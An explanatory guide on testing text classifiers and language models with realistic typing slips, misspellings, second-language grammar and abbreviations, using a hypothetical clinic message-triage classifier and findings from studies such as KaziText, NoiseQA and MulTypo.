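# Testing text classifiers with realistic misspellings, non-native English and shortened online writing

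## Why test classifiers on imperfect writing

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of writing one label from a fixed list. Examples are spam filters and the software that decides whether a forum post breaks the rules. Developers usually score a classifier by running it on texts that people have already labelled and counting how often it gives the same label. Those texts tend to have whole sentences and standard spelling. But the people whose writing it later labels mistype, spell by ear, write in a second language and shorten words.

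Suppose a clinic uses a classifier to sort the messages that patients send through its website. Messages labelled "urgent" go straight to a nurse, and the rest wait for the next working day. One patient writes, "My chest hurts and I cannot breathe properly". This clinic is invented, but *Secure Patient Messaging in Ophthalmology*, a study of messages from eye patients at a health system in Northern California, proposes software of this kind to pull out urgent complaints for faster review.

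A classifier's robustness is the degree to which it keeps giving the right label when the spelling, grammar or style of a message changes but the meaning does not. Testers measure it with perturbations, which are changes to a test text that should not alter its meaning or correct label. If x is the original message, x′ the altered one and f the classifier, testers need to check separately whether f(x′) equals f(x), which shows that the decision is stable, and whether f(x′) is the correct label. A classifier that labels both versions of the chest-pain message "not urgent" is stable but wrong both times.

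### Why a clean score can mislead

Most evaluations of language models assume clean input and report a single average. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, argue that such evaluations often overestimate how well a system will do in use. Even when the test set includes imperfect writing, an average can hide poor results for one group. Say the clinic's classifier gets 95 percent of cleanly written messages right but only 80 percent of messages from people who make many errors, who send a fifth of all messages. Its accuracy would be 95 percent on a clean test set and 92 percent on one with the real mixture of writers (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80), which still looks fine. Neither figure shows that the classifier mislabels messages from people who make many errors four times as often as cleanly written ones.

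Older software failed on patients' writing. Park, Hartzler and colleagues (2015), in *Automatically Detecting Failures in Natural Language Processing Tools for Online Community Text*, ran 9,657 posts from an online cancer community through MetaMap, a program that links words to a large catalogue of medical concepts and was designed for journal articles and clinical notes. MetaMap often found no match for patients' misspellings, such as "docotor", "byopsi" and "methastasis". Missed terms made up under 2 percent of the failures that the team's detection method found. In 82 percent of the failures, MetaMap linked a word to the wrong concept. For example, it linked "apt", short for appointment, to an organic chemical.

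Language models do much better. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025), a benchmark of patients' own accounts of their illnesses, describes them as surprisingly robust to misspellings and slang, but still prone to misreading unusual slang and rare dialect phrases.

The remaining weakness can still matter. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patient messages and asked four language models what the patient should do. Typos alone changed the advice about whether patients could manage the problem themselves in about 7 percent of cases, and about whether they should come in for a visit in about 3 percent. The shift towards less care was smaller, at about 2 percent for visits, and the team could not distinguish it from zero for self-management. The models were GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model, all much weaker than today's best.

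The task also affects how misleading a score on clean text is. When Zhao and colleagues added one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models' score on a multiple-choice reading test fell from over 50 to around 45. Their score hardly changed on a task closer to ordinary classification, judging whether one sentence follows from another. A developer therefore cannot assume that the clinic's classifier is either fragile or robust.

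### Arbitrary, searched-for and realistic edits

The easiest way to alter a test text is to change letters at random, turning "chest" into "chqst". This requires no data on how people write. It shows whether the classifier's decisions depend on exact spelling at all, and it can expose a crude keyword filter in minutes. But "chqst" isn't a typical misspelling, so the score doesn't show how well the classifier works for any particular group of users.

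Other testers try edits on a particular model and keep those that make it fail. Researchers call these adversarial edits, and they measure the worst case. *Adv-BERT* (2020) compared the worst case with random typos, using BERT, an early language model, to judge whether film-review sentences were positive or negative. BERT got 92.9 percent right on clean text and 86.1 percent with one typo in a randomly chosen word. Accuracy fell to 69.0 percent when the typo was in the word to which the model's output was most sensitive, but only to 91.7 percent when it was in the least sensitive word. The number of typos was the same each time, so a tester who reports only "one typo per sentence" leaves out the choice of word, which mattered most. The worst case is the right thing to measure when writers want to evade a filter, as spammers do, but the clinic's patients want the classifier to understand them.

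In a realistic perturbation, evidence of how a particular group of people writes determines which changes are made to the text and how often. Testing with these changes lets the clinic estimate how often the classifier will be right for its patients. The estimate can only be as good as the evidence, so this approach takes the most work of the three.

Realistic typos are worth the extra work because arbitrary edits can make a classifier look worse than its users would find it. Zhao and colleagues generated typos based on the keyboard layout and compared them with typos made by the same four operations without regard to layout. English-speaking raters judged about 10 of 15 sentences natural with the keyboard-based typos and about 5 of 15 with the others, though raters in Arabic saw no significant difference. The language models also performed better on the keyboard-based typos, possibly because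 their training text already contained many like them.

Random edits can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. They alter "and" as readily as "breathe", whereas people misspell the words they find hard, such as "byopsi" for "biopsy". In a message to a doctor, those are often the medical terms that carry the meaning. Realistic misspellings may therefore fall closer than random ones to the positions that *Adv-BERT* found damaging, even though the writers aren't trying to fool the classifier.

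### Why people's writing departs from the standard

Four causes account for most of the variation that matters here. The chest-pain message might arrive in any of these forms:

| Cause | Message |
|---|---|
| Typing slip | My chesr hurts and I cannot breahte properly |
| Misspelling | My chest hurts and I cannot breeth properley |
| First-language influence (Spanish) | It hurts me the chest and I no can breathe properly |
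| Deliberate shortening | my chest hurts n i cnt breathe prply |

A typing slip is a mistake in pressing the keys, made by a writer who knows the spelling, and its form depends on the keyboard layout. In "chesr", the writer hit "r" instead of the neighboring "t". In "breahte", the writer swapped "t" and "h", as tends to happen with letters that a touch typist types with different hands. Slips can also drop or add a letter.

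A misspelling occurs when a writer believes the wrong spelling is right, or guesses. It follows the sound of the word, so "breeth" reads aloud much like "breathe", while a typing slip such as "breahte" does not. Someone who thinks "breeth" is correct will probably write it every time and not notice it on rereading. A slip rarely recurs, and its author can usually correct it on sight. A program that draws a new random error for each occurrence of a word therefore imitates slips rather than misspellings.

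Writers working in a second language (L2) carry over habits from their first (L1). Spanish speakers say *me duele el pecho*, literally "it hurts me the chest", and put *no* before the verb. The version in the table contains no misspelled words, so a spellchecker would not flag it, and swapping letters in standard English would not produce it. L1 habits can also affect spelling, as when a writer spells an English sound using the rules of their first language.

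Shortening is a convention rather than an error. Someone who writes "n" or "cnt" knows the full forms and expects the reader to know the short ones. These conventions differ between communities. In the cancer forum that Park and colleagues studied, "rad" meant radiation therapy, and "BC" could mean breast cancer, blood count or before cancer. Rules based on keyboard layout or pronunciation would not generate "BC", so a tester has to find out what people in that community write.

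Imitating each cause of imperfect writing requires its own source of evidence: a keyboard layout, a record of how people misspell particular words, texts by learners with a known first language, or a list of abbreviations in current use. Errors also depend on the tools used to type. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) deals with errors from input method editors, the software that turns typed sounds into Japanese characters. A list of English typing errors would not include these.

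Gourabathina and colleagues used simple rules to insert typos and extra spaces into messages, and meant these errors to represent both patients who are less at ease with technology and patients with limited English. The results are decent evidence that small changes to a message can alter medical advice. They are much weaker evidence about how the models would treat a Spanish speaker, because the two groups have different difficulties and the test doesn't separate them.

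### How one letter changes what a model reads

A language model reads text in tokens, each a word or piece of a word, rather than in letters as a person does. A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which an algorithm has compiled from a large body of text. The most common algorithm, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new piece until the vocabulary is full. As a result, frequent words become single tokens, while rare words remain split into several. Each token has a number that points to a vector, a list of values the model learned in training, and the model's calculations start from these vectors.

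*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) shows how swapping the last two letters of "doctor" changes its tokens. The tokenizers of GPT-4o and Llama-3.2 both encode "doctor" as a single token, but neither has a token for "doctro". GPT-4o's tokenizer splits it into "doct" and "ro", and Llama-3.2's splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". Each model then receives vectors for these fragments instead of the vector for "doctor", and one of the fragments, "do", is also a common verb.

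Models are rarely trained on such fragments. *BPE-Dropout* (2019) points out that a tokenizer that always splits a word the same way keeps frequent letter sequences inside larger tokens, so they rarely appear alone. Common errors can be an exception. Altıntaş and colleagues note that a tokenizer whose source text contains "teh" often enough is likely to give it its own token, and a model can then learn what it means. A random string won't be common enough to get its own token, which is another reason to expect arbitrary edits and real errors to give different scores.

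A language model can often reassemble a word that has been split into fragments. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama2-7B's internal state at the last fragment of a word matched the vector for the whole word. When they forcibly split correctly spelled words, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", the two matched for more than 80 percent of words at the best layer. When they added a typo, the two matched for about 40 percent. The harm from typos therefore comes partly from the splitting and partly from the wrong letters.

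Research on word splitting alone supports the same conclusion. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) gave models the same text split into unusual tokens, with every character unchanged. During training, the models learned to treat the different splits more alike, but never entirely. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models generally do better on inputs in which no word is split, though rare words may explain part of this difference, since they tend to be common in texts with many split words.

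The clinic's model will probably receive "chesr" as two or three fragments. Whether the label changes depends on the rest of the message. A classifier typically turns its input into a score and marks the message urgent if the score passes a threshold. If "hurts" and "breathe" are spelled correctly, the score might drop from 0.95 to 0.85 and the message would still be marked urgent. The score is more likely to fall below the threshold if the message is shorter or also has a typo in "breathe".

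Some errors mislead a model without splitting a word into several tokens. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, 6 of their 14 models went from a right answer to a wrong one, although each word has its own token. Similarly, typing "a" instead of the neighbouring "s" turns "My chest hurts" into "My cheat hurts", which gives the model a familiar word with the wrong meaning.

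The same 14 models allow a rough comparison of the four causes because they differ only in their tokenizers and were tested on the same simple questions. Altıntaş and colleagues report the drop in accuracy as a share of accuracy on clean text. In English, the drop averaged 4 percent for grammatical errors, 14 percent for spelling errors, 15 percent for typos and 26 percent for abbreviations. These are small models, and the team did not equalise the amount of change across categories, so the order may not hold for a large classifier. Still, a test made up only of typos would have missed the most harmful category. One of the 14 models uses ByT5's tokenizer, which reads text byte by byte, so no fragment is unfamiliar to it. It lost only 6 percent on spelling errors but 28 percent on abbreviations, which leave out letters that would identify the word.

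## Choosing whose writing to imitate and how many errors to add

The tester first has to decide whose writing the altered texts should imitate. A usable description names the writers, the device and the medium, such as "adults whose first language is Spanish, writing on a phone in the clinic's chat window". "Patients" is too broad, since it covers both a retired teacher at a desktop computer and a teenager on a phone.

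The device matters because a phone's autocorrect turns some typos into real but wrong words. The medium and the recipient both affect how carefully people write. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared customers' messages to human service agents with their messages to chatbots, using a language model to rate each message from 1 to 5. Messages to human agents scored 5.3 percent higher for grammar and 14.5 percent higher for politeness, but were no more informative. If the clinic replaces a nurse's inbox with a chatbot, its old messages will probably be a little tidier than those the chatbot receives.

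One writer's errors also come in combinations. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) groups errors by kind of user. It combines misspellings with wrong words and phrases for L2 writers with low proficiency, and with an informal tone for "lazy" writers. This is better than adding each error type alone, but the groupings are based on the researchers' assumptions about such users. The clinic would need evidence of how often its own patients make each error. It would also need a separate set of altered texts for each group, because a message that combines a learner's grammar with a teenager's abbreviations may not resemble anyone's writing.

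### Where to find evidence of people's errors

The best evidence is a sample of messages from the intended writers, with corrections made by hand. Testers who can't get one have to rely on evidence about other writers.

Corrected learner essays are the richest public source. Annotators mark each error and write in the correction, so a tester can see the error in its sentence and count the correct words too, which makes it possible to calculate an error rate, the share of words that need correction. But the essays come from people with formal training in English, so they leave out people who picked up the language at work and never took a class. Essay writers also have time to plan and reread, and they rarely write "n" for "and".

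Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles, so a program can find typos by looking for words that an editor replaced with similar ones. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) inspected 320,000 pages this way and collected 9,370 typos in English and between 3,300 and 15,000 in each of five other languages. The resulting dictionary pairs misspellings with correct spellings but doesn't record how often people spelled the same words correctly, so it can't supply an error rate. It also covers only errors that someone noticed and fixed, in encyclopedia articles written by volunteers.

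Software projects keep a similar history of changes, or commits, which includes corrections to typos in comments and instructions. Those writers are programmers with a technical vocabulary. Search logs cover a much wider public. When someone retypes a query immediately with one word changed, the pair probably contains an error and its correction. However, a query of three or four words shows little about grammar, and the method misses errors that the searcher never noticed. Search companies also have privacy reasons not to publish their logs.

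Published lists of common misspellings are the easiest source to use. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) calls errors "hybrid" when a tester copies them from such a list into clean text, because people really made the errors, but not in those sentences. Lists usually omit how often each error occurs, and they mix typing slips with errors made by people who didn't know the spelling. *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) tried to separate the two in Wikipedia's list of 4,518 pairs. It kept plausible typing slips, such as a dropped letter or a neighbouring key, then discarded those that sounded like the correct word, which left 1,742 pairs. The filter agreed with human judgement on 83 percent of a sample of 100, so the exact split is uncertain, but most of the listed errors seem to come from not knowing the spelling.

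For shortened online writing, the best source is social media posts in which annotators have rewritten each unusual word in standard form. This process, called normalisation, usually leaves grammar unchanged. Counting words that aren't in a dictionary can overestimate the errors in posts. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Baldwin and colleagues (2013) in which about a quarter of the words on Twitter were missing from the dictionary. The figure for edited English was 17 percent, presumably because dictionaries often omit names and technical terms.

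Counting errors by hand, even in a small sample, can correct a tester's assumptions about which errors are common. Ravichander and colleagues read 150 questions from Yahoo! Answers, set aside deliberate spellings such as "thanx", and found 124 errors. Of these, 55 were missing or misplaced apostrophes. Only 31 looked like typing slips, and just one of those came from pressing a neighbouring key, the error that many typo-generating programs mainly produce. The sample is small and dates from 2010 or earlier, so phone users today may make different errors.

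### KaziText: a profile for each group of writers

Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, built a program, KaziText, that turns corrected texts into a perturbation model, the procedure that decides which words to change and how. It sorts errors into eight classes:

| Class | What KaziText changes |
|---|---|
| Diacritics | Removes accents from single letters or from a whole sentence |
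| Casing | Switches capital and small letters |
| Spelling | Adds, drops, replaces or swaps letters ("worng"), or substitutes a similar real word ("brake" for "break") |
| Suffix and prefix | Replaces a common ending or beginning ("doing" for "do") |
| Punctuation | Adds, drops or replaces a mark |
| Whitespace | Adds or drops a space |
| Word order | Rearranges several adjacent words |
| Common other | Makes other replacements that are frequent in the corpus ("a" for "the", "many" for "a lot of") |

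The classes contain no language-specific rules, so the same program works wherever corrected texts exist. The last class captures patterns specific to a language or group.

KaziText reads a file that lists, for every sentence, which words the annotators corrected and what they wrote instead. It counts how often each class of error occurs and converts the counts into probabilities. The probabilities for one group of writers make up that group's profile. Czech has four profiles: schoolchildren who are native speakers, native speakers in web discussions, second-language learners, and Romani children and teenagers.

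A tester can then scale a profile to any error rate. If the writers in the corpus err on 10 percent of words and the tester wants 5 percent, KaziText roughly halves every probability, which keeps the mix of errors the same. KaziText also measures the distribution of error rates across sentences. When it alters a text, it draws a rate for each sentence from that distribution and adds errors at that rate, so some sentences stay clean while others get several errors.

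The corpora differ widely in their error rates, which Náplava and colleagues calculate as a share of words and punctuation marks:

| Language | Writers and texts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | Native students' essays (LOCNESS) | 4.7% |
| English | L2 learners (NUCLE) | 6.6% |
| English | L2 learners (FCE) | 11.5% |
| English | L2 learners (Write & Improve) | 11.7% |
| Czech | Native students' essays | 5.8% |
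| Czech | Native speakers' web discussions | 15.6% |
| Czech | Romani children and teenagers | 20.3% |
| Czech | L2 learners' essays | 22.1% |
| German | L2 learners' essays | 16.8% |
| Russian | L2 learners and heritage speakers | 6.4% |

Native Czech speakers make errors nearly three times as often in web discussions as in school essays, so the medium can matter as much as whether the writer is a native speaker. Some of that difference is deliberate, since many Czechs leave out accents online. The rates are also inexact. In their experiments, Náplava and colleagues put Czech learners at 27.1 percent rather than 22.1. The rates include wrong articles and missing commas, so a test that adds only typos to 11 percent of words does not reproduce a learner corpus with an 11 percent error rate.

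### Whether the amount matters more than the mix

Náplava and colleagues used KaziText to test several language systems with errors in up to 30 percent of words. Performance fell roughly linearly as the error rate rose, and the decline was similar for groups of writers who made different kinds of errors. They concluded that the error rate mattered far more than the mix of error types.

This conclusion rests mainly on tests of systems from around 2020 on three tasks: analysing grammar in Czech and English, finding names in text, and translating Czech into English. The team also prepared tests of BERT on judging the sentiment of film reviews, which is closer to what the clinic's classifier does, but gives no figures for them. If the conclusion held for every classifier, the clinic could focus on measuring the rate of writing errors and worry less about their types.

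The experiments also contain exceptions. Converting all text to lowercase lowered the name-finding systems' scores by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale in English and Czech, because capitals help to identify names. In German, which capitalises all nouns, scores fell by 9 points. Removing every accent from informal Czech text lowered the translation system's score by about 10 points. KaziText also has no separate class for abbreviations, which were the most damaging category for the small models that Altıntaş and colleagues tested. The finding is therefore a reason to get the error rate right, but it doesn't justify imitating learners with random typos.

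Náplava and colleagues also tested whether training on KaziText's artificial errors helps a system handle real ones. They took 2,223 Czech sentences from users of the translation site Reverso, each with a hand-corrected version. Their translation system scored 50.9 on the corrected sentences and 43.3 on the originals, using BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. When trained partly on text that KaziText had altered, the system scored 50.5 and 47.0, which narrowed the gap from 7.6 points to 3.5. Running the uncorrected sentences through a grammar corrector first, without the extra training, raised the score only from 43.3 to 44.1.

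KaziText's errors must therefore resemble real ones in ways that matter for translation. This is weaker evidence that they work as a test, because the team didn't add them to the corrected sentences and check whether the system lost the same 7.6 points.

### Artificial and natural typos in NoiseQA

Ravichander and colleagues compared artificial typos with ones that people made, using 1,190 questions about Wikipedia passages. For the artificial set, a program gave each word a 25 percent chance of having one letter replaced with a neighbour from the same row of the keyboard. For the natural set, three people retyped the questions. They could see the original question, so they didn't have to guess spellings, but they couldn't see their own typing to correct it. About half of the retyped questions differed from the original by at least one character.

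Four question-answering systems, including BERT, lost an average of 11.1 points on the artificial set and 2.4 on the natural set. The score, F1, measures how well the words of the system's answer match the correct answer, out of 100. A reader might conclude that artificial typos are more than four times as harmful as real ones. But the program altered about 25 percent of words and the typists only about 9 percent. The loss for each percentage point of altered words was:

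- artificial typos: 11.1 / 25 = 0.44 points
- natural typos: 2.4 / 9 = 0.27 points

At 0.44 points for each percent of words affected, artificial typos in 9 percent of words would have lowered the score by about 4.0 points. So the higher typo rate would account for about 7 points of the 8.7-point difference between the two results, and the kind of typo for less than 2.

This calculation assumes that the loss is proportional to the error rate. The straight lines that Náplava and colleagues found make that plausible, as do the results of *Textraction* (2026), which tests a system that isolates sounds in a recording according to a written instruction. Depending on the type of typo, the sound quality fell by 0.9 to 1.5 decibels with typos in 10 percent of the words, 2.3 to 3.9 decibels with 25 percent, and 5.4 to 8.4 decibels with 50 percent. That is close to proportional, though the fall is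 slightly steeper between 25 and 50 percent. A classifier's accuracy may behave differently, because a label changes only when the score crosses a threshold.

The calculation also treats every altered word as equally damaged, although one typist's "WHat" for "What" is milder than a wrong letter. Its inputs are approximate. Ravichander and colleagues also report measured word error rates of 23.9 and 7.4 percent, which would change the results to 0.46 and 0.32. Individual systems also differ from the average. RoBERTa, the most robust of the four, lost 0.30 points per percentage point of artificial typos and 0.12 per percentage point of natural ones, a wider relative gap than the average. That ratio is unreliable, though, because RoBERTa lost only about one point in total on natural typos.

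For the clinic, even 9 percent is probably too high a rate for typing slips alone, because most patients can see what they have typed and will fix some of their mistakes before sending.

### Which words to alter

Two perturbation models with the same error rate can differ in which words they alter. BERT lost 6.7 points when Ravichander and colleagues put a typo in every conjunction, pronoun and article, and 11.7 points when they put one in every noun and adjective. They did not equalise the number of altered words, so the figures don't measure the harm per word, but they suggest that errors in content words do more harm. On questions that contained at least one word from Wikipedia's list of misspellings, inserting the listed typing errors lowered the score by 6.1 points.

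In some tasks, the result depends mostly on a few words. The instructions that *Textraction* tested contained about two command words each, such as "keep" or "remove". Misspelling only those words worsened performance by 6 to 7 decibels, about as much as misspelling half of all the words. In 13 percent of cases, it made the system extract the opposite sound. In the message "I cannot breathe properly", "cannot" has a similar role. The clinic could run a separate test that always misspells such words, but it should report the result as a worst case.

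Many tests unintentionally change which words get typos. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) leaves very common words such as "the" intact to keep the queries understandable. All the typos then fall on the remaining words, which makes a 10 percent rate harsher than it sounds. Ryu and colleagues leave words of one or two letters intact, which has a similar but milder effect.

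It is more realistic to choose which words to alter according to the cause of the error. Typing slips are more likely in long words because they take more keystrokes. If a typist slips on 1 percent of keystrokes, a three-letter word has about a 3 percent chance of containing a slip and a ten-letter word nearly 10 percent. A program that picks every word with equal probability therefore puts too few slips in long words. Misspellings, by contrast, should go in the words that the group is known to get wrong. Apostrophes are another good place for them, since they caused the most errors on Yahoo! Answers.

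### The rates that tests use

Few tests base their error rate on measurements of real writing. Zhao and colleagues asked people to judge sentences with typo rates of 10, 40 and 70 percent, and the raters found the text less natural as the rate rose. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses rates of 5, 10, 20 and 30 percent. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) prompts a language model to play a careless user who mistypes roughly one word in five.

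An error rate of 10 percent is within the range for English learners, although their figure includes grammar and punctuation errors. Rates of 30, 40 and 70 percent are higher than the rate for any group in the KaziText corpora. Tests at those rates can show where a classifier starts to fail, but not how well it will do in ordinary use.

Ryu and colleagues treat 30 percent of words as the typo rate closest to authentic text, because Lyddy and colleagues (2014) found that about a quarter of the words in text messages depart from standard spelling. But that count covers all non-standard spellings, including deliberate ones such as "u" for "you", so it supports a high rate of abbreviations better than a high rate of typos.

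### Error rates in messages to chatbots

The most direct recent measurement comes from *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026), which used an automatic grammar checker on 1,000 English conversations between people and chatbots. It reports an "error rate" of 9.17 without stating the unit. If that means errors per conversation, users made about 6 errors per 100 words, since they wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. If it is already a rate per 100 words, they made about 9. Either rate is close to those in English learners' essays. The conversations all had at least four user messages on a single task and came from older collections, so they may not represent how people write to chatbots now.

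Automatic checkers also flag correct words as errors. In *PromptSet* (2024), a collection of instructions that programmers had written for language models, a spellchecker flagged nearly 28,000 words. Removing capitalised words and words with underscores left 16,989. When two of the researchers checked 200 of those by hand, only 33 to 40 percent were real errors. The many drug names in patients' messages could cause the same problem. Checkers also miss errors that form another real word, such as "cheat" for "chest".

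Asking a language model to write like a patient isn't a reliable way to get realistic errors. Liu and colleagues had models play the users in the same tasks and told them that people make typos and tend to be lazy about typing. GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 scored only 2 to 3 on the measure where real users scored 9.17. GPT-5.2 scored 9.9 when told simply to act as a human user, but about a third lower, 6.5, when given a more detailed character.

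### Setting the rate, the range and the spread

The clinic could start with 200 messages drawn at random from the group it wants to imitate. Two people independently correct each message, changing only what is wrong and marking deliberate abbreviations separately. They also note the type of each error and the word it affects, to set the perturbation model's probabilities later. If the messages contain 8,000 words and 640 of them need correction, the central error rate is 8 percent.

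That figure is less certain than one might expect from 8,000 words, because errors cluster in the messages of particular writers. To estimate the uncertainty, the clinic can draw 200 messages at random from its sample, allowing repeats, and recalculate the rate. After repeating this 1,000 times, it can use the middle 95 percent of the rates as a reasonable interval. If some patients sent several messages, the clinic should draw patients rather than messages.

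A tester with no messages to measure has to take an error rate from other data and test a wider range. For L2 writers of English, 10 percent is a defensible central rate for all errors combined, with a range of 5 to 20 percent. The upper end allows for informal writing, which had a much higher error rate than native students' essays in the Czech corpora. A test that adds only typing slips should use a much lower rate, perhaps 2 to 5 percent, because slips made up a quarter of the errors on Yahoo! Answers.

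With its own sample, the clinic can base the range of error rates on how much its writers vary. It might test at 4 percent, at the central 8 percent, and at the rate of the tenth of patients who make the most errors, say 18 percent. The clinic should estimate this top rate from patients who have written at least a few hundred words, because a single short message is a poor guide to a writer's rate. One error in eight words is already 12.5 percent.

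A deliberately excessive error rate, such as 30 percent, is also worth testing, labelled as a stress test. Ryu and colleagues had four language models decide which of two people, if either, a short text pointed to. At a nominal typo rate of 30 percent, GPT-5.4 changed its decision on 1.7 percent of the texts and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 10.7 percent. If the clinic's classifier's output barely changes at 30 percent, it matters little whether the true error rate is 6 or 9 percent.

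The error rate should also vary from text to text, as it does in KaziText. Suppose the average is 8 percent and every message has 12 words. If all patients make errors at the same rate, 6.5 percent of messages will contain three or more errors. If half of them make errors in 2 percent of words and the other half in 14 percent, the average is unchanged, but 11.6 percent of messages will contain three or more. A classifier is most likely to get these messages wrong, so a test with a uniform rate could miss many of its mistakes.

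After generating the texts, the tester should count how many words changed, because the error rate often differs from the one set in the program. At a nominal rate of 30 percent, the methods that Ryu and colleagues used altered from 16 percent of the text, for missing punctuation and capitals, to 47 percent, for a combination of error types. In short texts, different settings can also produce the same number of errors. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* shows an eight-word query at rates of 10 and 25 percent, and both versions contain one typo.

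## Imitating typing slips and common misspellings

Once the tester has chosen an error rate, a program can generate typing slips for any word using a few rules based on the keyboard, even for a drug name that isn't in any list. To produce common misspellings, it needs a record of what people have typed, with separate records for misspellings that come from a writer's first language.

### Generating slips with MulTypo

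Zhao and colleagues made the keyboard-based typos described earlier with a program called MulTypo, which covers physical keyboards in 12 languages. The tester supplies a text and an error rate, and MulTypo takes these steps:

1. It multiplies the error rate by the number of words and rounds the result to get the number of slips.
2. It draws a word at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length.
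3. It draws a letter in that word. The first letter has a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, with the weights rising evenly in between, because typists rarely get the first letter wrong.
4. It draws an operation. Replacing a letter, deleting one and swapping two each have a probability of 28.25 percent, and inserting one has 15.25 percent.
5. It makes the change, halves the word's weight and returns to step 2 until it has made enough slips.

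The message "My chest hurts and I cannot breathe properly" has eight words. At a rate of 0.1, that gives 0.8 slips, which MulTypo rounds to one. The words have these chances of being drawn:

| Word | Letters | Square root | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| My | 2 | 1.41 | 8.5% |
| chest | 5 | 2.24 | 13.5% |
| hurts | 5 | 2.24 | 13.5% |
| and | 3 | 1.73 | 10.5% |
| I | 1 | 1.00 | 6.0% |
| cannot | 6 | 2.45 | 14.8% |
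| breathe | 7 | 2.65 | 16.0% |
| properly | 8 | 2.83 | 17.1% |

MulTypo weights words by the square root of their length when it chooses where to put a typo, so it is twice as likely to draw "Properly" as "My". If every keystroke carried the same risk, "Properly" would be nearly four times as likely, so the square root still puts rather few slips in long words. MulTypo skips one-letter words, so if it draws "I", it draws again.

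Suppose MulTypo draws "properly" and then its sixth letter, "r", which has a 16 percent chance. The operation determines the result:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace "r" with a neighbouring key | propetly or propeely |
| Insert a neighbouring key after "r" | propertly |
| Delete "r" | propely |
| Swap "r" with the next letter | propelry |

Only the keys immediately to the left and right count as neighbours, so "r" can become "e" or "t" but not "f", which is in the row below. MulTypo swaps two letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them, so it can produce "propelry" but not "proprely", since the left hand types both "e" and "r". If it replaces the second "r" in "properly" with "t", the message becomes "My chest hurts and I cannot breathe propetly".

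At a rate of 0.25, the message would get two slips. The first would halve the weight of "properly", leaving it about a 9 percent chance of being drawn again, so the second would probably fall in another word.

MulTypo doesn't alter numbers, whether they are written as digits or as words such as "three". Zhao and colleagues accept that this is slightly unrealistic, but it is sensible for the clinic, because changing the number of tablets a patient took could change the correct label. But MulTypo doesn't check whether a slip has produced another real word, so it can turn "chest" into "cheat".

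The rounding in step 1 makes the number of slips in short messages vary much less than it does in real ones. At a rate of 0.1, every message of six to fourteen words gets exactly one slip. At 0.05, the eight-word message gets none, because 0.4 rounds to zero. The clinic can restore some variation by drawing a different error rate for each message before running MulTypo.

### How natural the slips look

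In the ratings mentioned earlier, at least 15 people per language each rated 30 sentences, half from MulTypo and half from a naive program that ignores the keyboard. English speakers judged about 10 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, against about 5 from the naive program. The paper's text mentions seven languages, but its table lists twelve, and MulTypo scored significantly higher in all of them except Arabic.

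These ratings are weaker evidence than they look. The instructions defined natural typos as ones people might make on a physical keyboard, and gave errors influenced by adjacent keys as an example. That example pointed raters towards the feature that distinguishes MulTypo from the naive program. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, also preferred MulTypo, but it judged the sentences under the same instructions, so its preference doesn't remove the bias. In some languages, many of the raters were not fluent. For Georgian, 9 of the 15 described their knowledge of the language as basic. Two thirds of the sentences also had typo rates of 40 or 70 percent, far above those of ordinary writing.

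### What the slips do to language models

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, all small by current standards. Typos lowered scores most in mathematics. The Qwen models' score on school-level problems fell from around 40 on clean text to around 27 when 70 percent of words had typos. The task closest to the clinic's was judging whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, even the OLMo models lost less than 10 points at the same typo rate, although they were trained mainly on English and the test was multilingual.

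Typos tended to lower larger models' scores less. With typos in 10 percent of words, the average score fell by 9.9 percent for the smallest Gemma model and 3.7 percent for the largest, but the Qwen family showed no such trend. Training the models to follow instructions raised their scores but didn't make them more robust to typos, and neither did adding more worked examples to the prompt. At the same typo rate, Qwen's scores fell by 5.6 percent in English and 17.5 percent in Bengali, so a multilingual clinic can't assume that an English result holds for patients who write in other languages.

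Models coped better with keyboard-based typos than with naive edits, but the advantage was clear only on some tasks. When Zhao and colleagues compared the two on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the gap was statistically significant at every error rate in mathematics and reading comprehension, but at none in sentence inference. For a classifier, then, modelling the keyboard may matter less than getting the error rate right.

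In another comparison, they gave a Gemma model of similar size naive edits, MulTypo's slips and real errors from Wikipedia's edit history. The errors came from the collection made for *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*. These were the scores on two of the five tasks:

| Task | Words altered | Naive edits | Wikipedia errors | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 10% | 56.3 | 57.7 | 55.8 |
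| Sentence inference | 40% | 48.8 | 50.2 | 49.3 |
| Sentence inference | 70% | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.2 |
| Mathematics | 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| Mathematics | 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| Mathematics | 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

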